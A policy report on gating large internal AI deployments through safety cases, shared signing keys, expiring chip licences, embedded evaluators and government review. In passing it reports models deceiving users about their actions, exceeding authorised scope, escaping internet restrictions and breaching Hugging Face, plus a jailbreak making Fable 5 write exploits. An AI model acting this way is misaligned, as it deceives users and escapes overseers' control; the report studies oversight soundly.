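OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

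Those stages limited the size of the model but not how many copies people ran. OpenAI could not reverse a stage, since anyone could keep the weights they had downloaded. It also could not control the pace alone, because two computer scientists published their own replica of the full model in August.

People still disagree about the lessons of the episode. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. The company's new account of that approach did not mention staged deployment.

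In 2026 companies staged releases by limiting who could use a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first and also limited the model's cyber functions. Both companies kept the weights, so they could withdraw access if something went wrong, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 after publishing its weights.

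A stage is a real check only if a model can fail it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the release was cancelled because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

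In November 2026, OpenAI described its stages for deploying a model. The model moves from sandboxed research to practical use by employees and then to outside users, and it must pass a safety review before each move. But the middle stage is the same whether the company runs ten copies or 300,000, so a rule for large deployments would need to divide that stage into several steps.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI resumed its research in a way that was closer to the ladder above. The company restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code and assessed each workload before it resumed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to the more secure environments,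 which is sensible because the results of that work can help in deciding whether the rest should follow.

### Safety cases as a condition

The evidence for each stage could be a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about safety "in a given context". An argument that covers 10,000 copies whose work people check does not automatically cover 300,000 copies that can edit the training code, so the developer would need to revise its case before each increase.

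In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

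Some details of OpenAI's guidelines would improve any staged permission. According to 卜, in the news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who had not helped write the safety case would look for its flaws and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and each could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims. The developer would prepare a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new discovery, such as a software flaw, undermined the safety case.

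OpenAI needed such a plan on 20 September, when its model reached the internet, which disproved an assumption in its safety case. A useful safety case therefore lists its assumptions and identifies which ones would end the permission if proved false.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. The Indian Express notes that they also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The hypothetical developer could follow all of them while training its model and then run 300,000 copies without making another safety case.

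In late 2026, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds that would set stages for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, favoured measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, the test would focus on how reliably monitors can spot bad behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. That test would work well alongside limits on scale, because the bound on failures at each stage depends on what the monitors can catch.

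### How a nuclear plant reaches full power

American nuclear regulators have approved new reactors in steps for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules allow it to license a new reactor to load fuel and run tests at up to 5 per cent of its rated power before the emergency plans for the surrounding area have been found adequate. A full-power licence requires that finding. Under the commission's guidance on start-up testing, the operator then raises the power gradually, testing at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.

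The evidence required grows with the harm an accident could do. A reactor that has run only briefly at low power contains far less radioactive material, so the commission can postpone the question of evacuation. An AI rule could work the same way. A developer might start with 5,000 chips after showing that it could stop the copies quickly, but before using 150,000 it would need to show that outside companies could withstand an escape.

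The comparison with reactors is limited because engineers understand how a reactor behaves at different power levels and can measure its power directly. Nobody has an equally good theory of how 300,000 copies of a new model will behave, so small-scale tests of AI deserve less trust than low-power tests of a reactor. AI licences should also be much shorter than American reactor licences, which can run for 40 years, because a developer could replace its model several times in a single year.

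A nuclear plant can also stall partway through licensing. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received a low-power licence in 1985, but the county and state governments refused to take part in evacuation planning because they did not believe people could get away in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted a full-power licence in 1989, the same year the owner agreed to close the plant. It never operated commercially. If the governments were right about evacuation, they prevented a serious danger, but settling the question before the plant was built would have been much cheaper. An AI developer should likewise know what the last stage requires before it begins the first.

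### Keys that several parties hold

A law can punish a developer for expanding from 5,000 chips to 150,000 without permission, but it can't physically prevent the expansion. Cryptography could prevent the model from running without the approvers' consent.

One method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret number, such as the key to an encrypted file, into n shares. Any k of them recover the secret, while fewer than k reveal nothing. To let any three of five bodies recover the number 7, one can choose a curve whose value at zero is 7, such as

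f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five bodies receive the curve's values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this type, so the first three bodies can calculate the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. With only two points, there is a matching curve for every possible secret. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that fewer than three shares reveal nothing about the secret.

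A developer could encrypt its model's weights and split the key among five bodies, so that any three could unlock them together. The mathematics of this technique, called secret sharing, is well established, and software for it exists. The weakness is that the developer trained the model and may have kept an unencrypted copy. Secret sharing also suits a single decision better than approval in stages. Once three bodies have combined their shares, anyone who copies the key can open the file again, so the bodies could not approve the first stage and then block the second.

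A start switch that several parties control would avoid that problem. Sastry and colleagues describe AI chips that begin a job only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. Each party keeps its own key and signs one request at a time, so a signature for 25,000 chips would not permit the use of 75,000. The parties could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and the switch could cover inference as well as training.

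Parts of this technology already exist. Multi-party signatures are a known technique, and American nuclear weapons have long had locks called permissive action links, which require more than one authorised person to unlock them. But chips that block unsigned AI work are only an idea. Sastry and colleagues call it speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme circumstances.

A developer could build a weaker version now, in the software that assigns jobs to its chips. Its own engineers could change that software, and Sastry and colleagues warn that software controls generally have this weakness. But someone would have to tamper with the software deliberately, and an auditor might find the traces.

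The number of signatures required determines how the switch is likely to fail. Suppose that each of five keys has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable in a given year and a 5 per cent chance of falling into a thief's hands. If these events are independent, the risks are:

| Signatures required | Too few keys available | Thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
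| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five keys makes theft very unlikely to succeed, but one lost key or one holdout can then stop everything, and a holdout might demand a favour in return for signing. Sastry and colleagues worry that a veto gives each holder enormous power over technical progress. Requiring three of five seems a better default for the early stages of the ladder, and four of five for the last. The figures for theft would be far too low if all five bodies kept their keys in the same brand of device, because one flaw could expose them all.

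The signatories also need details of the model and its safeguards to judge a plan, and the developer will want to keep some of those details secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a job stayed below a compute limit. It would be much harder to prove that the job was safe, so some signatories would still need to see confidential material.

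### Licences that run out

An approver may also need to end a permission it has already given. Sending a "stop" message to the chips is unreliable because the owner controls what information reaches them and could block the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires, so the chips stop unless the approver renews it.

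The design puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor can check for a valid licence before it allows certain work. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

For the second stage of the ladder, a licence might name the model, list 25,000 chips and expire after 60 days. The developer could also bind itself. Petrie and colleagues describe irrevocable commitments that an owner programs into its chips for a fixed period and that others can verify by checking the chips. The hypothetical developer could lock its chips to the first-stage cap for 44 days, and approvers could verify the lock themselves.

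Whoever issued the licences would have great power over the chips' owners. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest a baseline of work that the chips could do even without a licence. It might include running models that authorities had already approved, so the invented developer's older model could keep running if a licence lapsed. The baseline might also exempt clusters too small to be dangerous. For large deployments that exemption needs care, because a developer could spread 300,000 copies over many small clusters. Mistakes in the baseline would be hard to correct, since no one could easily force owners to update it.

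When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, some AI chips already had features the design needs. They could encrypt data during use and verify certain facts about a computation, and researchers had used this to test a model without the developer and the tester revealing their secrets to each other. The full design did not yet exist. Petrie and colleagues were confident that engineers could build some version of it, but expected early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules.

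The most obvious way around a licence is to use chips that do not need one. If 100,000 of the hypothetical developer's chips were too old to have the licensing mechanism, the developer could run 200,000 copies of its AI on them without a licence. Encrypting the weights so that only licensed chips can read them would close this gap, unless someone stole an unencrypted copy.

A thief who stole a signing key could also issue licences to chips until an update made them reject the key. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install updates every three months or stop working, which could let a thief use the key for three months. Weekly updates would shorten that to a week, but then a week-long breakdown at the issuer could shut down every chip. Sastry and colleagues add that hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use a remote off-switch to shut down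 computers that people depend on.

People would still have to inspect the project even if it ran on secure chips. The chips could count operations and identify an approved model, but might not detect whether its answers went to customers or to the team building its successor. They might also register several cooperating models as separate systems.

Cloud companies could enforce a simpler licence without new chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a customer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before receiving the compute, and could lose access after a violation. They would not leave the decision to the cloud company, which profits from selling more compute. This could work soon for developers that rent their chips, but not for the invented developer, which owns all of its chips.

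### Licences with a meter

Aguirre's licences for a set amount of use would work like a prepaid electricity meter. The allowance for the first 30 days of the ladder would be 150,000 chip-days. Such an allowance would limit the total work the copies could do, even if the approvers were slow to notice a violation.

A meter alone would not keep the deployment small. The developer could put all 500,000 chips on the project and use up the month's allowance in just over seven hours, before anyone had reviewed the first results. The licence therefore needs to limit the rate of work as well as the total. It also needs an expiry date, or the developer could save its allowance and use it after the evidence behind the permission was out of date.

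Cloud companies already meter their customers' computing use for billing. Metering that a chip enforces against its own owner is still a proposal. An owner who found a way to reset the counter could use the same allowance repeatedly.

Compute accounting, a check described by Petrie and colleagues, would help. Each chip would issue signed receipts for its work and idle time, and an auditor would compare the total with the data centre's capacity. If a developer reported 150,000 chip-days for the project but the receipts covered only 80 per cent of the data centre's capacity, the developer would have to explain the rest. The auditor would also need to count the data centres, because chips in an undeclared building would issue no receipts.

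## Who decides inside a developer

Licensed chips and shared signing keys are still proposals, so for now the hypothetical developer's managers decide how to use its 150,000 chips. Leading developers do have rules about who must review a risky model first, but these mostly concern dangerous capabilities and public release. Under the published rules, nobody outside management has a clear right to stop a company from moving a large share of its compute to a new internal project.

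### What the companies' own rules provide

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. It may advise approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, as published in April 2025, the company's leadership has the final say on whether to approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

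OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even for a model that meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. It is less clear whether the committee could stop an internal deployment, because the agreement mentions halting releases but also gives the committee oversight of development.

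Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made such decisions. Before deploying a model that might be dangerous, they had to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need either's approval. The officer also had to ensure that safety work received enough resources, which is the nearest thing in these documents to a say over compute. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

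The trustees hold no Anthropic shares but can choose a majority of the company's directors. This gives them a lot of influence over who runs the company, but little over a deployment that is about to start. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind has the rule closest to the invented case. In September 2025 it extended its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal deployments. Once a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research, the company's own governance bodies must review a safety case before such a deployment, as they already did before a public launch.

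| Who | Public release | Internal deployment | Allocation of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | Decides | Decides |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Advises | No stated role |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees and can halt | Oversees, power to halt unclear | No stated role |
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer (2025) | Decide | Decide | Decide |
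| Anthropic's board and trust (2025) | Hear the reasons first | Unclear | No stated role in the policy |
| Google's governance bodies | Review the safety case | Review it above set capability levels | No stated role |
| Employees | May object or resign | May object or resign | May object or resign |

Under OpenAI's arrangement, the invented research plan would get a safety review because staff were about to use a new model, not because of its size.

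Advisers also need staff to do the testing. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Apollo's plan for in-house use

The 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues is the fullest attempt to write rules for this gap. It proposes extending companies' existing safety policies to internal use. Before letting its own staff use a new model, a developer would test it for "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

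The developer would then adopt an internal usage policy specifying who may use the model, what they may do with it, and under what conditions. Access would be tiered by need, and the highest tiers might require a security clearance. For example, the developer could let all its researchers question the model, let one team run a thousand copies, and require separate approval before anyone lets the copies edit training code.

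Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an oversight board for internal deployment, would enforce the policy and together supervise deployment decisions through technical monitoring and human review. Before internal use began, the developer would also write a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would plan with governments for emergencies that these measures failed to prevent. Stix and colleagues expect each measure to have weaknesses and rely on the others to compensate.

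The comparison covers rules on biological agents, chemicals, pesticides, drugs, medical devices, experimental aircraft and research reactors. In the United States, a scientist who wants to work with the most dangerous pathogens must first pass a federal background check, even if the pathogen never leaves the laboratory. A company can usually test a new pesticide on up to ten acres without an experimental-use permit, but needs one for a larger trial. The pathogen rule controls who has access, while the pesticide rule takes effect once testing reaches a certain scale, long before anyone sells the product.

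But in both cases a government agency grants the permission. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, and call their plan a first prototype. An oversight board whose members the chief executive could replace would have little more independence than the Safety Advisory Group. To make the board a real check, a developer would have to protect its members from dismissal and give them the power to refuse permission, including when the team on a project they had already approved asked for more chips.

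### The safety board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major deployments of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he believed the test had used an early GPT-4 without the board's approval.

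Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that a small test had included an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand. The central claim is now well supported, because Microsoft confirmed it despite having the most reason to deny it.

OpenAI's executives did not tell its directors about the missed approval. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an employee told one of the directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told the directors that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

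The board could use its right to approve only if Microsoft brought the model to it. Microsoft already had the model and the computers to run it, so it could start the test without anyone's approval. Starting the test triggered no automatic response, and by Kokotajlo's account the safety board did not stop the wider launch after learning of the test. If there had been a technical lock, even one in ordinary scheduling software, someone at Microsoft would have had to bypass it deliberately. A standing duty to report every new deployment to the directors would have been even easier to set up.

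### When the board dismissed the chief executive

OpenAI's directors had a much stronger formal power, which they used on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

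The directors clearly had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. But a company that loses nearly all its staff is worth little, even to a non-profit board that wants to control it. The employees had no formal vote, but they prevailed because they could all go to the same well-funded rival. They had real power, but in this case it protected the chief executive.

Dismissal is also a clumsy way to settle a disagreement about a model. When a committee can hold back a single deployment, everyone else has much less to accept, and staff have less reason to revolt over a delay of a few weeks. The narrower power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has is therefore easier to use, at least for releases.

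### The promise of a fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Developers rarely make public promises about how they will divide their computing capacity.

Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had resigned that month and written that it had been struggling for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team at about the same time. The company has not published figures that would settle the matter, but Leike's public statement supports the anonymous accounts.

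The wording left OpenAI considerable discretion over how much computing power to provide. If it had secured, for example, the equivalent of 100,000 chips by July 2023, a fifth would be 20,000. If the company later grew to 500,000 chips, that would be only 4 per cent of the total. "Over four years" could mean 20,000 chips for the whole period or 5,000 each year. Fortune's sources said that the company had no clear method for calculating the figure.

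Even if OpenAI had set a precise figure for the team's share of chips, someone would have needed the authority to demand them. The team's leaders had to ask the managers who also allocated chips to products and new models, and no published rule required the board to check the result. OpenAI could have required a monthly report on the team's chips to the committee of directors, and the committee's approval for any shortfall. Anthropic's published figures for its safety research suggest that a developer can do this accounting.

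### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

This time the people with doubts learned of the fault before the release, and customers could get access only through OpenAI. It was also a relatively easy time to decide against release. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the company gave up an improvement rather than its whole product. It had also just paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and another incident would have been very damaging.

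Public accounts don't make clear whether the safety staff refused to approve the release or advised Altman against it and he agreed. The difference will matter if he disagrees with them in the future. The refusal applied to a release, not to further training from the same base, so GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a safety review can stop a product but weak evidence that one could stop an internal research project.

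### Evaluators inside the building

All these decision-makers belong to the developer or do business with it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside examiners who work inside a developer with ongoing access to its systems and records. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators who work inside a developer can examine a model during the months of internal use that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which testing the model alone cannot reveal.

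Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

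OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their safeguards during training, tests and internal deployment, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the non-profit laboratory's six-week visit to OpenAI, which are tighter than Anthropic's terms with METR. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff and decides each request for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, and it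 will tell the public which requests OpenAI declined. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The published terms support that conclusion.

For the invented developer, the ban on publishing would cover the entire project because its model is internal. The evaluators could warn the directors but not the public.

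Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another weak point. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should not have other significant business with the laboratories they examine. A firm that could lose consulting contracts has a reason to soften its report. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

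The team of six METR employees is also very small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic was running about 30,000 research agents at a time in August, or 5,000 for each of them. The evaluators can realistically only check whether the company's monitoring works and sample the rest.

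No published term lets any of these evaluators stop a deployment. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore classify them as checkers who lack control, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the visits may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could give the findings more influence without granting evaluators a veto. It could promise that once an evaluator objects in writing, the project stays at its current size until a named executive has replied and the directors have read the objection and the reply.

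### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document at the White House. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so the "accord" and the "Joint Commitment" in press reports are the same agreement.

The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that get into systems unexpectedly. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure managers fix the problems.

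Under this structure, bad news reaches people who do not report to the chief executive, which would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022. But the accord has no standards for what auditors must test, who qualifies as independent or what the committee must do about a serious finding. Companies do not have to publish the audits. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace any director, so an "independent" director may be less independent there than at a company with dispersed shareholders.

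The accord also creates no penalties. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise. That would punish a false claim about audits, but a company that had never promised to follow its auditor's advice could still deploy against that advice.

The signatories spent the first two months mostly making arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also links METR's access to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies agreed on dates on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal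 team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

None of the four layers requires anyone's consent before deployment. If the hypothetical developer had signed, it could start all 300,000 copies tomorrow and show the auditor its monitoring records afterwards.

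### Telling outsiders who can refuse

Disclosure is a weaker duty than consent, but it could at least let outsiders learn whether a consent right exists. Charnock and colleagues list four categories of information that a developer should disclose about internal deployment: the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, the safety measures, and governance. Some of this could go into public system cards and the rest into private reports to regulators.

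Governance is probably the safest category to publish in full, since knowing who can halt a project doesn't help a competitor build a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask for that person's name, the date the arrangement took effect, and a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. If nobody has used or tested the power to halt a project, they would have the company say so.

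One proposal would have the company record each important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse course. The public would see a summary, and an outside supervisor would read the full record. If OpenAI and Microsoft had kept such a record in 2022, it would have shown whether anyone had approved the India test.

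### Whether wider sign-off makes a company slow and leaky

Executives have two practical reasons to limit how many people review and approve a release. Each additional approval takes time, and OpenAI conceded in November 2026 that its safety reviews slow its releases. Additional reviewers might also leak secrets. CNA relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

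The worry about secrets has some force, because the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, can also be the information that reveals a danger. Evaluators who move between companies could also let a secret slip to a competitor, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. To address this risk, the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

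But few extra people are involved. If the hypothetical developer has 2,000 researchers, adding six evaluators enlarges the group that might leak by 0.3 per cent. The evaluators can work on the company's devices and in its offices, as Transluce's staff will. A developer can also withhold its most valuable secrets and still share a great deal, as Anthropic's exclusion of model designs shows. An approver deciding on the 150,000 chips needs to know what the copies can access, how the monitors performed and how quickly staff can stop the work. Very little of that would help a rival train a better model.

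How long approval takes depends on when the approvers start. Evaluators who have followed a model through training can judge a deployment plan much faster than a committee new to the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long they take to build a system alongside how long they take to check it, which would show whether review causes their delays.

Deciding quickly can also cause delays later. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, replies in Global Security Mag that models going rogue are a business risk too. After its breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI went two weeks without some of its most important training, and in November California sued the company over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents of lost control. A review that added a week and prevented one such incident would have saved OpenAI time. This argument is weaker for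 harmless projects, because review would delay them without preventing any incident. That is another reason to keep the threshold for review high.

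## What governments can require before deployment today

By December 2026, American, European and Chinese authorities all had some way to examine a frontier model or stop its release. Most of these powers take effect when a developer offers a model to someone else. A developer that uses its model only in-house may have to write reports, but it doesn't need permission to start using it. The hypothetical developer with 150,000 chips plans to use its model this way.

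### A voluntary thirty days

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary federal review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. Officials also help choose the "other trusted partners" who receive the model after the government's 30-day period.

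This is the weakest form of review, and it does not depend on the number of chips or copies. The order excludes almost all internal deployment, because the 30-day period is counted back from a planned release and never begins if the hypothetical developer doesn't plan one.

The order's bar on mandatory licensing is narrow. It says that nothing in "this section" authorises a licence, so agencies cannot use the voluntary framework as the legal basis for one. But another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement on a model ten days later without breaking the order. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

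Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 5 August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. She said roughly 100 organisations had early access to covered models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do well on a published test. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long given public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Without a public threshold, a developer cannot tell during training whether its model will be covered and has to ask.

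### How Commerce stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

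Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to keep all foreign nationals off both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, and therefore the government's consent, for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

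The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic says the danger was slight. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check it by running the same requests on those models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. If they were right, the suspension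 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet counts as a release, since the user receives an answer but never sees the weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

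The department could reply that someone who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the rule on exports within the United States excludes compiled software, even though people can also reverse-engineer that with enough effort.

Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible. He says model weights fit the law well and some dangerous answers might count as controlled information. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which he says suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic did not sue, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion's filing, so the negotiations left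 the legal question open.

The directive also affected internal use, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. But the directive restricted who could use the model, not how much work the model did. Under a similar directive, the hypothetical developer could assign only American citizens and permanent residents to its project and still run all 300,000 copies.

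### Eighteen days, nineteen days or two weeks

Published accounts disagree about how long the suspension lasted. Anthropic's own dates explain why.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the controls and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
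| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days (Spencer Fane), and the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days (De Mooy). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the period down to two weeks, which is accurate only for the time until Mythos 5 was approved on 26 June.

The letter that ended the controls came with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing it and did not provide for a hearing or appeal.

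Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A licensing authority would describe its work the same way, yet Lutnick wrote this four weeks after the order that disclaimed licensing.

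### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

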